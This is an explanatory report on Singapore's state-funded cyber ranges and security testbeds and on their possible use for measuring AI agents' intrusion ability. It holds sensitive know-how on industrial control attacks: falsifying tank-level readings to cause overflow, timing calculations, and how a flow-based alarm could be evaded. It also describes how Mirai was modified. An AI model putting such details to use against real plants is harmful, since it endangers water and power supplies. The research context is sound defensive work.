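# Singapore's state-funded cyber ranges and security testbeds, and their possible use for testing AI hacking ability

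## What are cyber ranges and testbeds, and which ones does Singapore fund?

A cyber range is an isolated computer network that people or programs can attack and defend without touching a live system. Armed forces and companies train on ranges, and researchers use them for experiments that would be illegal or dangerous elsewhere. Singapore's government funds several such installations in its universities and armed forces. Together they reproduce office networks, water plants, a power system, a ship's control systems and a 5G mobile network.

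The usual definition of a cyber range, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is an interactive simulation of an organisation's network, systems, tools and applications, connected to a mock internet. *ARCeR* (2025), a paper on using AI to set up ranges automatically, repeats that definition and lists the parts of a range as machines, networks, storage, software tools, and a way to replay attacks and run malware under controlled conditions.

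The terms "testbed" and "range" overlap, and the literature does not agree on how. *Security-Enhancing Digital Twins* (2023) treats a range as a type of testbed used for training and testing. *A review of cyber ranges and test beds* (Ukwandu et al., 2020) instead quotes a definition that makes a testbed a type of range, "a configurable and extensible cyber range with simulated industrial processes". It is clearer to distinguish them by purpose. Ranges are mainly for training, according to a 2013 survey that Davis and Magrath conducted for Australia's defence science organisation, cited in *Recommendations for Model-Driven Paradigms for Integrated Approaches to Cyber Defense* (2017). A testbed is a physical or virtual research installation where people try out attacks and defences and measure the results. Several of Singapore's facilities serve both purposes.

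In a cyber exercise, a red team attacks and a blue team defends. In Nato's Cyber Coalition 2026, run from a range in Estonia, some 1,800 people from 34 countries spent seven days defending digital versions of their own states. A red team of Nato hackers attacked the Irish defenders, trying to steal classified data, cripple the energy grid and interfere with satellite communications. One of the two Irish teams lost control of its virtual grid for perhaps 10 or 15 minutes, according to The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026).

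### A sensor, a controller and a pump

Many of Singapore's facilities deal with operational technology (OT). *Enhancements to the Cyber Defence Test and Evaluation Centre* (2022), from the country's Ministry of Defence (MINDEF), defines OT as hardware and software that monitor and control devices, processes and infrastructure. Information technology (IT), by contrast, stores and transmits digital information.

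In a simple water plant, a pump fills a tank and a sensor measures the water level. The sensor sends each reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that repeatedly applies a few rules. It starts the pump if the level falls below half a metre and stops it if the level rises above two metres. A supervisory system (SCADA) gathers readings from this controller and many others, so that an operator can watch the whole plant from a desk.

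Suppose an intruder gets between the sensor and the controller and replaces every reading with 0.4 metres. The controller follows its rules correctly, so it keeps the pump running and the tank overflows. If the SCADA system takes its numbers from the same controller, the operator's screen also shows a nearly empty tank.

When a thief copies a customer database, the harm depends on what he does with the copy, whereas in an attack on the tank the harm falls on machinery and on whoever depends on the water. The intruder may not need any secret data, but he does need to know how the tank, the pump and the control rules fit together. Staff can rebuild a wiped server from a backup, but they can't restore a burnt-out pump that way, and cutting the controller off from the network during an attack may itself stop the water supply.

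IT and OT systems also connect to each other. MINDEF warned that compromising any one of them could give attackers a way into the rest of the armed forces' network. An attack on a pump can therefore begin at an office computer, and a range that contains only the pump leaves out that first stage.

### Three ways to build one

The most direct way to reproduce the tank is to buy a real one. The iTrust research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) has done this on a larger scale, with water treatment, water distribution and electric power testbeds that it describes as industrial-grade. Real pumps take time to start and real sensors give noisy readings, so an attack that succeeds on such equipment has at least worked under real physical conditions. However, the equipment is expensive and takes up a lot of floor space. Resetting is slow, because somebody has to bring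 the water back to its starting level and check that nothing broke. Some attacks are too destructive to try on equipment that the laboratory needs to reuse.

Virtual machines cost far less. A virtual machine is software that behaves like a complete computer, and one physical server can host many of them. An office network consists of computers, so a virtual copy loses little: the machines can run real operating systems with real flaws, and real malware can infect them. The National Cybersecurity R&D Laboratory (NCL) at the National University of Singapore could simulate more than 1,000 computers when it opened, according to Out-Law News' *Singapore launches cybersecurity lab in university*. Engineers can save the state of every machine beforehand and restore it afterwards, usually within minutes, or run several copies at once. However, virtual machines don't reproduce physical equipment.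 A virtual controller can execute its rules, but it has no pump to switch on. A virtual office network also lacks the staff who would normally generate e-mail and web traffic, so unless the organisers generate artificial traffic, an intruder has unrealistically little activity to hide among.

A digital twin is a software model that simulates the physical behavior of one particular installation. Engineers can build it from equations for the flow of water or train it on recordings of the real plant; *Security-Enhancing Digital Twins* calls these a physical model and a data-driven model. A twin resets at once, and an attacker can wreck a simulated pump repeatedly for only the cost of electricity. But a twin can be unreliable in states that its builders never described or recorded. A model trained on months of normal operation may predict normal operation very well and still give a worthless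 answer about a pump running against a closed valve. Attackers try to cause such abnormal states, so engineers need to check a twin against real equipment before anyone relies on it for security work.

Builders mix the methods. In a hardware-in-the-loop setup, for instance, a real controller runs against a simulated plant. The Singapore Armed Forces' (SAF) Cyber Defence Test and Evaluation Centre (CyTEC) has a variety of virtual OT systems, and its trainees can also control SUTD's physical water and power testbeds remotely in real time.

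*A next-generation platform for Cyber Range-as-a-Service* (2021) describes NIST's slightly different classification. Simulation ranges run on virtual machines, overlay ranges run on top of real networks, emulation ranges have dedicated network hardware, and hybrid ranges combine these types. Overlay ranges are more realistic than simulation ranges but very inflexible, which is the same trade-off between realism and convenience. Davis and Magrath, however, reserved the word "simulation" for software models of real objects, which are closer to a digital twin than to NIST's virtual machines. A claim that a result "held in simulation" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which meaning the writer intended.

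### AI agents as attackers

The attacker on a range can be an AI agent, which is an AI system that plans steps, uses tools and acts on a computer to reach a goal. An AI intrusion test measures how far such an agent can get in breaking into a network and moving through it. The testers give the agent a starting point, a target and a time limit, and record its progress. Then they restore the network and run the trial again, because one success may be luck. Easy resets therefore matter even more for these tests than for training, where a team may go through a scenario only once.

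Singapore already sends AI agents into range networks, but to test its defenders rather than the agents. In November 2026 the organisers of its annual Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise (CIDeX) set hundreds of agents against the country's cyber defenders. Kong (2026), in *Annual Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise features AI cyberthreats for the first time*, reported for the broadcaster CNA that the agents could take control of a simulated network within hours. Measuring the agents' ability would require keeping the network, the starting point and the defenders' behaviour the same in every run. A training exercise has little reason to do that, since its defenders are supposed to improve during the week.

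### The facilities

Of the four institutions that matter here, the National Integrated Centre for Evaluation (NiCE) is a poor fit for the word "range". It tests individual hardware and software products, including by physically attacking the hardware, and helps their makers get them certified. Nanyang Technological University (NTU) and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), the civilian national authority, opened the S$19.5 million centre in May 2022 (CSA, 2022). A test at NiCE can establish whether a device resists tampering, but not what an intruder would do with the device once inside a company's network.

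| Facility | Host | Funder or founder | Opened | What it reproduces | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCL | National University of Singapore | National Research Foundation | 2017 | Large computer networks under attack | Researchers, companies, students |
| SUTD replicas (SWaT, WADI, EPIC, MariOT, Cyber5G) | iTrust at SUTD; Cyber5G with the armed forces | SUTD and the Ministry of Defence founded iTrust; the ministry co-developed the water and power replicas | iTrust 2012; Cyber5G 2025 | Water treatment (SWaT), water distribution (WADI), electric power (EPIC), shipboard systems (MariOT), a 5G network (Cyber5G) | Universities, companies and government agencies, in Singapore and abroad |
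| CyTEC and the SAF Digital Range | Singapore Armed Forces | Ministry of Defence | CyTEC 2015; first phase of the digital range due in 2026 | Office networks and critical infrastructure systems | Military cyber defenders, national agencies, operators of essential services |
| NiCE | NTU, with CSA | NTU and CSA as joint founders | 2022 | No network; a laboratory for testing products | Manufacturers, product evaluators, students |

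iTrust's public list of testbeds gives no opening year or funder for individual replicas, so the table names the centre's founders instead. The list also omits Cyber5G, which SUTD and the armed forces' Digital and Intelligence Service (DIS) launched on 12 November 2025, according to *AI Joins the Fight in National Cyber Defence Exercise* in the military magazine Pioneer. NCL's size at its opening is a little uncertain. VietnamPlus' *Singapore operates 6-million-USD cyber-security lab* reported that it had more than a thousand computers, while Out-Law News reported that it could simulate that many, which would take much less hardware. The university planned to triple the capacity by the end of 2017.

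MINDEF expected to complete the armed forces' digital range in 2026, according to its *Update on the Digital and Intelligence Service (DIS)' Capability Development Efforts*. By February of that year, the plan, or at least its wording, had changed. In *Cyber Defence Test and Experimentation Centre (CyTEC) and Sectoral Cyber Defence Teams* (2026), the ministry promised only a first phase, with an upgraded CyTEC at its core. It is also changing the "Evaluation" in CyTEC's name to "Experimentation".

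iTrust and NCL work together under the name CyberSG Labs. iTrust brings the industrial equipment and NCL the computer networks, which gives researchers a way to follow an attack from an office machine down to a pump.

### Why a small state built them

In 2013 Singapore's government began a National Cybersecurity R&D Programme to build up research skills and make the country's digital systems more trustworthy. The programme paid for research grants, university centres and joint projects with industry. Its shared testbeds were meant to make experiments safe and repeatable. The programme led to NCL, which opened in February 2017 with S$8.4 million from the National Research Foundation, the state's research funder (Techgoondu, 2017). Outside the programme, the Ministry of Defence set up iTrust with SUTD in 2012, and the armed forces opened CyTEC in 2015 as their own training range.

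Ministers usually explain this interest by the country's exposure to cyberattacks. Singapore is a regional commercial and financial hub, and hackers have repeatedly targeted its government bodies and businesses, according to Defense News' *Singapore unveils new cyber-focused military service* (2022). In February 2026, Defence Minister Chan Chun Sing argued that the tight coupling of systems in a deeply digital country creates a larger attack surface and blurs the line between civilian and military targets, The Straits Times reported in *MINDEF to deploy sectoral cyber teams to help defend critical services*.

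Earlier that month the authorities had disclosed that a hacking group, UNC3886, had attacked all four of the country's major telecoms operators. The attackers took no sensitive data and did not compromise the core of the 5G network. The case supports Chan's point about exposure, but he was speaking thirteen years after the research programme began, so his account better explains why the state keeps spending than why it started. Attacks abroad also played a part in the intervening years. MINDEF cited attacks on fuel pipelines and power distribution systems when it described the cybersecurity task force it had formed in December 2020.

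Officials also had a commercial motive, which they stated openly. Testing equipment is expensive and few people know how to use it, which keeps small firms out of security evaluation. A shared public laboratory lowers that barrier. CSA expected NiCE to strengthen Singapore's "branding as a cybersecurity hub", and in 2023 it put S$62 million over four years into a programme office at NTU to turn research into commercial products (CSA, 2023). The two motives conflict somewhat, because serving foreign customers means letting them into the laboratory, while there are good reasons to keep most of them out of a military range.

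AI has since given the government another reason to spend. In October 2026 Senior Minister K Shanmugam presented a national cybersecurity strategy against AI-enabled threats. Singapore would defend itself with the best AI models it can get, and try to act earlier and match its attackers' speed, according to CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models* (2026).

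## What can researchers do at the National Cybersecurity R&amp;D Laboratory?

Researchers at NCL can borrow a set of computers, connect them into a network they design and attack it with real malware. The laboratory belongs to the School of Computing at the National University of Singapore (NUS), and universities, companies and government bodies share its machines. It also offers malware samples, recorded attacks and a few ready-made networks, including a simulated power plant.

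### The machines and the data

NCL dates from 2015, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA launches the CSA-National Cybersecurity R&D Lab Scholarship (NCLS)* (2022), though it officially opened in 2017. Out-Law News reported that research institutions and companies were by then using it for about 20 projects, on subjects such as software security, cloud storage and urban transport. Siew (2017), in *New S$8.4m cyber security lab in NUS to boost capabilities*, thought its main attraction was scale. A researcher with a few machines can't imitate a distributed denial-of-service attack well, because such an attack floods its target with traffic from thousands of computers.

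The agency counted 300 nodes, or physical computers, in October 2022, and NCL (2024) listed "300+" two years later. A cluster of that size is unlikely to have opened with a thousand physical machines, so most of the thousand computers in the early reports were probably simulated, with three or four on each machine. The later counts leave out simulated computers, so they don't show whether the planned tripling took place.

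By 2024 NCL also offered graphics processors and "bare metal", meaning a whole physical machine with no virtualisation. Bare metal is useful because some malware behaves harmlessly if it detects that it is running in a virtual machine. Neither the agency nor NCL said how many users the laboratory had, but the agency planned to fund up to 40 master's students over three years, all with access to the laboratory.

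When the laboratory launched, VietnamPlus mentioned a large collection of malware for research and teaching. The public data repository is much smaller. NCL's page listed five datasets in November 2025. The laboratory can also replay attacks, including those by "advanced persistent threats", which are patient, well-funded intruders who often work for states. Researchers can use a replay to test several detection tools on the same attack. Replays are less useful for testing responses, because a recorded attacker doesn't adapt when blocked.

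NCL's ready-made power plant simulates two generators, 16 sensors, a PLC and a SCADA screen on a few virtual machines (NCL, 2022). The user logs in through a web browser, presses a start button and watches the screen. After some minutes, parts of it turn red because a scripted attack has started falsifying the sensor readings. This is fine as a demonstration, but the user doesn't do much. NCL has also built a railway network, which it used for digital forensics questions at Locked Shields, Nato's large cyber defence exercise in Estonia (NCL, 2024). NCL also hosted Singapore's first CIDeX exercise in 2022.

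### One experiment from start to finish

*A Secure Contained Testbed for Analyzing IoT Botnets* (Kumar and Lim, 2019) gives an unusually full account of an experiment at NCL. Kumar and Lim, both engineers at NUS, studied Mirai, malware that takes over poorly protected devices such as internet cameras. In October 2016, attackers used Mirai against Dyn, a company that helps computers find websites, and knocked out services including Amazon, Twitter and Netflix.

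A researcher first needs an account. NCL's guides start at the login page, so the best description of the earlier steps comes from the manual of DETERLab, the American testbed whose software NCL adopted. On DETERLab, the head of a research group creates a project and invites the members, and students can't create one.

The researcher then describes the network in a short text file. One line might join machines A and B with a 100-megabit link, and another might put B, C and D on a shared local network. The file can also specify each machine's operating system and address. To create a slow link, the testbed adds a machine in the middle to delay the traffic, according to the DETERLab manual. Because the same file produces the same network each time, colleagues can repeat the experiment, and researchers could test an AI agent repeatedly on the same network.

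Next the researcher asks for the machines, which is called "swapping in". The software finds free computers that fit the description, loads an operating system onto each and connects them. SLU's *CS493*, a university course handout on DETERLab, warned students to be patient and wait for an e-mail. Kumar and Lim's machines each had two Intel Xeon processors and 64 gigabytes of memory. They ran emulated Raspberry Pis (small, cheap computers) on these machines to stand in for the cameras, with ten behind each of two gateways. They also added ordinary computers, a victim server and the servers used to control Mirai.

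A device infected with Mirai searches the network for others that accept remote logins and tries a list of factory passwords. When one works, it reports the address to a server, which logs in and installs Mirai on the new device. At first this failed at NCL because Mirai never received the username prompt from the emulated devices. Kumar and Lim recorded a normal login between two of their machines, byte by byte, and rewrote the login part of the malware to match. The infection then spread, but the repaired Mirai might spread at a different rate from the original.

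Kumar and Lim also ordered a few infected devices to flood the victim server. The flood reached about 48,000 packets per second, and the server began to drop requests from a legitimate user. A second type of flood, at about 46,000 packets per second, caused congestion that ended when the attack did. The experiment reproduced how a Mirai attack works, but with a tiny fraction of the estimated 2.5 million devices that Mirai had infected by late 2016. The hardware could probably have supported many more devices, since an earlier project they cite ran 600,000 virtual machines on 520 computers. The network connections were a firmer limit. Each NCL machine had at most two, so Kumar and Lim put all the servers on one local network. In their view this didn't affect the infection or the attack, but it would matter to anyone studying how such a flood travels across the internet.

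NCL wrote OctoBot to generate background traffic. It runs many small programs, or bots, that each imitate one human activity, such as opening a web page. In a demonstration by NCL (2022), the user starts with two bots, raises the number to 100 with one command, and sees the visits to a web server climb on a monitoring page. The bots in the demonstration only browse at random, so they will not open a fraudulent e-mail from an intruder.

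The same monitoring page collects the server's logs, while Kumar and Lim captured the network packets themselves. After copying the results somewhere safe, the researcher "swaps out" the experiment, and the machines return to the common pool. NCL's two guides don't cover what happens to the machines next, but on testbeds of this family, the software reloads a machine's disk with a clean system, which overwrites any malware left on it.

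### Keeping the malware in

Mirai spreads by itself and could have escaped the laboratory through a single open connection, so Kumar and Lim used a cluster with no internet access. Because the infected devices couldn't reach Google's public DNS service, which Mirai uses to find its control servers, the researchers had to set up a local substitute. An isolated experiment needs a copy of every outside service that the malware or the infected devices depend on.

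DETERLab was a little less strict. According to its *Using Your Nodes*, researchers reached their machines through a gateway server, and the machines could fetch common software from a local store. The management software set the network switches so that each experiment's machines could exchange traffic only with one another. Researchers needed permission from the staff to connect two experiments, or to connect an experiment to an outside computer. DETERLab's *Federation Users Guide* describes this as permission "to open holes in DETER's containment", since traffic through such a hole would appear to come from the testbed itself. NCL took over the same software, so it could separate experiments in the same way, though its guides don't say when its staff would allow an exception.

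### The DETERLab inheritance

There is good evidence that NCL used DETERLab's software. Kumar and Lim wrote in 2019 that the NCL testbed was based on software from DETERLab, and NCL calls the installation the "NCL Deter Testbed" in its OctoBot guide.

According to *DeterLab Testbed for Cybersecurity Experimentation* (Benzel, Mirkovic and colleagues, 2023), DETERLab was a public testbed for security research and teaching that had run continuously since 2005. Researchers and students could use it remotely from almost anywhere. USC-ISI, the University of Southern California institute that operated it, counted 1,042 researchers from 46 countries who had worked on it and more than 20,000 students who had used it in class.

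The institute began modernising DETERLab in 2020, as *USC ISI's DeterLab Testbed Gets a Makeover* (Bhagi, 2020) reported. It has since replaced DETERLab with SPHERE, which runs on different management software, Merge. SPHERE's planned equipment includes PLCs, household devices and machine-learning hardware, a much wider range than DETERLab's ordinary computers. The old DETERLab manual now opens with a notice that sends readers to SPHERE.

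If NCL still uses the DETERLab software, it has to maintain a system that its original developers have abandoned. The laboratory may be phasing it out. The simulated power plant of 2022 and the laboratory's most ambitious project since then both ran on a separate NCL service built with OpenStack, a widely used open-source system for running a cloud.

### A power grid made from files

The 2022 power plant has one fixed layout, and building another by hand takes knowledge of both electrical engineering and computer networks. Researchers at Illinois at Singapore, an offshoot of the University of Illinois, worked with NCL on software that automates most of this work. *Towards Automated Generation of Smart Grid Cyber Range for Cybersecurity Experiments* (Mashima, Roomi and colleagues, 2024) compares the software to a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into something a computer can run.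 The input is a set of files in the Smart Grid Modelling Language (SG-ML).

Grid operators already have many of these files, because SG-ML reuses an international standard for substations, IEC 61850. The standard files describe each substation's electrical layout, its computer network, what each device can do, and the links to other substations. A working simulation needs much more than this, so the user has to add how much power customers draw over time, the current at which a breaker should trip, which device measures which line, the rules for the PLC, and a list of the values that the operator's screen should show.

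The software uses this to generate a simulated grid and a virtual network of devices. The devices include intelligent electronic devices (IEDs), small computers that measure the current in a line and can open its circuit breaker. If a researcher sends a forged "open" command to an IED, it carries out the command and records the change in a database. At its next step, the grid simulator reads the database, recalculates the power flows, and passes back new measurements, which travel through the PLC to the operator's screen. Users can also attack with standard hacking tools. They still have to do a few steps by hand, such as starting the PLC and loading its rules.

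One desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory could run five substations with 104 IEDs, recalculating the grid every tenth of a second. That is fast enough for people watching a screen that updates about once a second. But the simulator calculates only the steady state into which the grid settles, not the swings on the way there. This rules out some of the experiments for which a virtual grid would be most useful. In the Aurora test, for example, American researchers destroyed a generator by cyberattack. Mashima and colleagues point out that no laboratory would let anyone repeat this on its own equipment. Their simulator can't repeat it either, because the damage came from violent forces within fractions of a second. They also produced a virtual copy of EPIC, the physical power testbed at SUTD, with one PLC in place of several. It ran, but they report no comparison of its readings with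 those of the real equipment.

The next step was to offer this at NCL as a "cyber range as a service". *ADSC creates platform for cybersecurity research* (Smith, 2023) describes the plan, in which users would upload a model and NCL's machines would run it, with many users working at once. The team also wanted to record real attackers on a decoy system and turn the recordings into attacks that any user could launch. The National Research Foundation funded the work through an NCL grant.

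*CRaaS* (Chng, Ng and colleagues, 2024) reported a working prototype of the smart-grid range on NCL's cloud in September 2024. NCL did not name the range when it listed its cloud services at a trade exhibition the following month, although the heading "custom cybersecurity environments" might have covered it. It is therefore doubtful that the prototype became a regular service.

Researchers can use the underlying software without NCL. Roomi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) released it as open source with example models in *Auto-SGCR*. The nine comparable systems they examined all depended on proprietary software. *SG-ML* (Roomi, Hussain and Mashima, 2025) later described the file format in detail. A researcher with a good desktop computer can now build and attack a small virtual grid at home, but a class of thirty students who each need their own grid would still want a cluster like NCL's.

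## How do the replicas of water, power, ship and 5G systems work?

The replicas at SUTD contain the physical equipment that NCL's virtual networks lack. The water treatment plant, SWaT, is the oldest. Much less is known about the ship and 5G replicas, MariOT and Cyber5G, which only opened in 2025.

### SWaT's six stages

SWaT opened on 18 March 2015. Singapore's water treatment plants already had heavy physical protection, but a director of PUB, the national water agency, said at the time that their automated systems also needed protection from cyberattacks. PUB's engineers worked with the university's researchers at every stage of the design, according to SUTD's *SWaT* (2015). Commercial system integrators then built the plant to normal industrial practice.

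The result is a small but complete treatment plant that produces about 19 litres of clean water a minute. iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* describes six stages:

1. A valve lets raw water into a storage tank, and a pump sends it on.
2. Dosing pumps add chemicals that disinfect the water and correct its acidity.
3. A second tank feeds an ultrafiltration unit, whose membranes hold back bacteria and other particles larger than 0.1 micrometres.
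4. Ultraviolet lamps destroy leftover chlorine, which would damage the membranes in the next stage.
5. A reverse osmosis unit pushes the water through these finer membranes and splits it into a clean stream and a reject stream.
6. Two tanks collect the two streams, and a pump uses the reject water to rinse the ultrafiltration membranes.

Clean water can go back to the first tank or on to WADI, the water distribution replica. The designers chose to reuse the water because it is scarce in Singapore, and a plant that runs day and night would otherwise waste a lot of it.

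The plant has many instruments for its size. *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) lists 51 sensors and actuators (devices that perform physical actions, such as pumps and valves). *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (Adepu and Mathur, 2018) gives 42. The difference of nine equals the eight backup pumps on the longer list plus one pump that had not yet been installed, so the two counts probably describe the same plant.

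*Model-Based Security Analysis of a Water Treatment System* identifies only two important differences between SWaT and a full-size industrial plant. The full-size plant has larger components and several parallel lines to increase its capacity. The parallel lines could matter a good deal in an attack, because an operator who suspects an attack on one line can shut it down and keep supplying water from the others. An operator can't do this in SWaT because it has only one line.

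SWaT is also slow to start. When Goh and colleagues emptied every tank and switched the plant on, the first tank took about five hours to reach its working level, and the tanks in stages 3 and 4 took about six. A researcher who repeats an experiment from an empty plant therefore waits most of a working day each time.

### From the tank to the operator's screen

Each stage has its own PLC, made by Allen-Bradley, a common industrial brand. The tank at the start of stage 3 has a level sensor called LIT301, and its readings pass through most of the plant's control system.

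The sensor produces an electrical signal, which a remote input/output unit near the tank converts into network messages. These travel around a small ring network to the stage's controller, PLC3. *MiniCPS* (Antonioli and Tippenhauer, 2015) explains that industrial engineers like rings because data can still get through if one component fails, and the network recovers within milliseconds.

Each of the six stages has a ring like this, known as level 0. The six controllers exchange data over a separate network, level 1, in which every device connects to a central switch. Level 1 also includes the SCADA workstation, the operator's screen and the historian, which is a server that records the plant's data. PLC3 stores the water level under a name, or "tag". The SCADA workstation requests the tag's current value and displays it, and the historian saves one value every second.

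The messages on level 1 use the EtherNet/IP protocol, where "IP" stands for "industrial protocol". Engineers can use it to read sensor values, change a device's settings or load a new program onto a controller. An intruder who gets onto this network may be able to do the same.

The level reading also has to reach PLC1, which controls P101, the stage 1 pump that fills the stage 3 tank. PLC1 regularly reads the level from PLC3 and compares it with fixed markers. According to Adepu and Mathur, PLC1 starts P101 when the level falls to the "low" marker and stops it when the level reaches "high". Between these markers, the pump stays as it was, which keeps it from constantly switching on and off. Two more markers, "low low" and "high high", lie further out. PLC1 uses the same kind of rule to open and close the raw water valve of the first tank.

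The effect of a false reading depends on where the intruder inserts it. On the stage 3 ring, he can change the number before it reaches PLC3, so that PLC1, the operator's screen and the historian all receive the same wrong level. On level 1, he could change only the messages from PLC3 to PLC1. The pump would then run for too long while the screen still showed the true level, and an attentive operator could step in, since the SCADA workstation can override the controllers. He could also change only what the operator sees. Antonioli and Tippenhauer give the example of an operator who fills a tank by hand while watching a false level on the screen, and makes it overflow even though the controller is working correctly.

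The designers also gave the intruder a choice of ways in. Urbina et al. note in *Attacking Fieldbus Communications in ICS* that many of the links between sensors and controllers can run over either a cable or a wireless connection, and a manual switch selects between them. The wireless network has a password, but Kang and colleagues point out that the sensors have too little computing power to encrypt their data, so someone who gets past the password may be able to read the messages and inject false ones.

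Researchers can also see all of the control logic and load their own code onto the controllers. This access is probably the best reason to have a replica, because no water company would let outsiders do the same on a plant that supplies drinking water.

### How long until the tank overflows?

If an intruder freezes the LIT301 reading while P101 is filling the stage 3 tank, the pump will keep running. PLC1 stops the pump only when the reading reaches the "high" marker, so any constant value below that marker has the same effect.

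For a tank with straight sides, the water level h changes according to a mass balance:

dh/dt = (inflow − outflow) / tank area

As an example, a tank might have an area of 1.5 square metres, an inflow of 2.5 cubic metres an hour, no outflow and 0.4 metres between the water and the rim. These numbers are illustrative, not SWaT's official dimensions. Outflow can stop in normal operation because the pump that empties the stage 3 tank stops when the next tank is full, according to *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020).

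The level then rises at 2.5 / 1.5 = 1.67 metres an hour, or about 2.8 centimetres a minute. The water reaches the rim after 0.4 / 1.67 = 0.24 hours, or a little over 14 minutes.

How long the tank takes to overflow depends heavily on the outflow. If the next pump is running and removes 2 cubic metres an hour, the level rises at only 0.33 metres an hour and the operators have 72 minutes. If it removes 2.5 cubic metres an hour or more, the tank never overflows and the attack has no visible effect. An intruder who wants to cause a flood therefore has to attack when less water is flowing out than in. The level rises at a rate equal to the net flow divided by the tank's area, and a larger plant also pumps more water, so a larger tank doesn't necessarily give the operators more time.

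*Quantifying Attacker Capability Via Model Checking Multiple Properties (Extended Version)* (2018) contains a simplified model of SWaT's first tank, with a capacity of 1,200 and an outflow of 0.44 per step. If the units are millimetres and seconds, the water level in that model falls by 0.44 millimetres a second when nothing flows in. The level in the example above rises at a similar rate, 0.46 millimetres a second, so the illustrative numbers are at least plausible for SWaT.

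Goh and colleagues tried something similar on the real plant. They shut down P101, so no water could leave the first tank, and held the tank's level reading at 700 millimetres for 12 minutes. At the rate in the example, the true level would have risen by about 330 millimetres in that time. If the water started near 700 millimetres and the rim is at 1,200, the tank would have taken about 18 minutes to overflow. After the attack, the readings took nearly two hours to settle.

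An attacker can also falsify the reading more subtly by changing it gradually. In one attack on the stage 3 tank, the reported level fell by a millimetre every second while the flow meters showed the tank filling. The mass balance reveals the contradiction. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) uses a version of the mass balance equation fitted to SWaT's recorded data, with an extra term for sensor errors and unmetered water.

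Adepu and Mathur put a similar check inside SWaT's own controllers. The code predicts each tank's level from its inflow and outflow, and raises an alarm if the predicted and reported levels differ too much on average. The check relies on the flow meters, so an intruder who also falsified their readings, and kept them consistent with the reported levels, could in principle get past it.

False readings can also run a tank dry. In another attack, Adepu and Mathur held the first tank's reading at 790 millimetres while the tank was emptying. PLC1 therefore did not let in more water, and when the stage 3 tank ran low, PLC1 switched on P101 as usual. Once the real level in the first tank had dropped to about 150 millimetres, there was too little water to pump. The flow fell to zero, and P101 became noisy and could have overheated if left running.

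Adepu and Mathur add that a mechanical cut-off on the pump would prevent this damage. Whether a false number can destroy a machine therefore depends partly on simple protective hardware that has no network connection, and a replica's builders must decide how much of it to include. They face the same choice with spare pumps. In one recorded attack on SWaT, the researchers turned off pump P101, but its backup kept the water flowing.

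### WADI: getting the water to customers

SUTD built WADI, which opened in July 2016, because the pipes, pumps and reservoirs of a water distribution network are spread over a whole city, whereas a treatment plant sits behind a fence. iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* describes two raw water tanks, two raised reservoirs, six tanks that represent customers, and a return tank. Water flows from the reservoirs to the customer tanks by gravity or through booster pumps. When a customer tank is full, the water drains into the return tank for reuse.

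WADI moves about 38 litres of water a minute at full flow. SWaT can supply at most half of that, and WADI also takes water from PUB's public supply. When the link between the two plants is open, researchers can trace how an attack on the treatment plant affects the distribution network.

Much of WADI's control equipment is the same as SWaT's, with some additions for long distances. Remote terminal units connect distant equipment to the control room, gateways translate between EtherNet/IP and an older protocol called Modbus, and some data can travel over a mobile phone connection. Researchers can also stage physical attacks by opening a leak, injecting a chemical into the water, or causing a water hammer, the pressure shock that occurs when moving water stops suddenly.

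A false level reading has wider effects in WADI, because other parts of the plant depend on the same number. *Investigation of Cyber Attacks on a Water Distribution System* (2019) describes an attack in which the researchers changed the reading of the raw water tank from 48% to 40%, which WADI's rules treat as dangerously low. The controller opened the inlet to refill the tank and stopped sending water onwards. The tank overflowed while the reservoirs drained, and customers eventually got no water.

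### EPIC, and how a power attack can spread

SUTD opened its power replica in May 2017, with guidance from Singapore's Energy Market Authority. Like a national grid, EPIC generates power, transmits it and delivers it to users, but all of it fits into a few rooms and a roof. iTrust's *Electric Power and Intelligent Control (EPIC)* divides it into four parts:

- Generation has two generators and a connection to the university's own electricity supply.
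- Transmission has a transformer that changes the voltage on the way to the users.
- The micro-grid adds 110 solar panels and a set of batteries, which help out when it is cloudy or the main supply fails.
- The smart home contains the equipment that uses the electricity. It includes a motor, several adjustable loads, and the two water plants.

*EPICTWIN* (Kandasamy, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) lists EPIC's power ratings. Each generator can supply 10 kilovolt-amperes (kVA), roughly enough for a few electric kettles. The solar panels can produce 34 kilowatts and the batteries 18 kilowatts, while the two adjustable load banks can draw 45 kVA. The generators can't carry the full load alone, so EPIC also needs power from the solar panels, the batteries or the university's supply.

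EPIC's generators, breakers and protective devices are real, but electric motors powered by the university's supply turn the generators, instead of the turbine or engine a power station would use. EPIC burns no fuel, so researchers can attack the controls of a generator but not a boiler or a fuel system.

PLCs made by the German company WAGO open and close the circuit breakers. The network has five sections, one for each part of the grid and one for the SCADA system, and fibre-optic rings provide a second route if a cable fails. EPIC uses the international substation standard IEC 61850, which is also the starting point for the virtual grids at NCL. Under this standard, protective devices signal faults to one another with messages that typically arrive in under four milliseconds, while slower messages carry measurements and commands between the devices and the SCADA system.

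EPIC's most unusual feature is that, since an upgrade, it can power the SWaT and WADI water plants at the same time, so researchers can study how an attack spreads from one essential service to the next. iTrust (2025) says that its three plants together are, "to the best of our knowledge", the only physical testbed of this kind in the world.

If both water plants were running on EPIC's power and an intruder opened the breaker that supplies them, SWaT's pumps would stop immediately and no more clean water would flow to WADI. WADI's booster pumps would stop too, but its raised reservoirs could still supply customers by gravity until they emptied, at least if the valves stay open without power. A city would have a similar delay, and its length would depend on how much water the reservoirs held when the power failed. To estimate the delay from separate models, a researcher would have to know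 in advance how every pump, valve and controller behaves during a power cut. With the connected plants, the researcher can cut the power and measure the delay.

The water plants can also affect EPIC, because their power use changes as pumps start and stop. An intruder in SWaT who switched on several pumps at once would increase the load on EPIC. The change might be noticeable because EPIC's generators are so small, but it would be a poor guide to the effect on a national grid, where one water plant's pumps are a tiny part of the demand.

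### MariOT and Cyber5G

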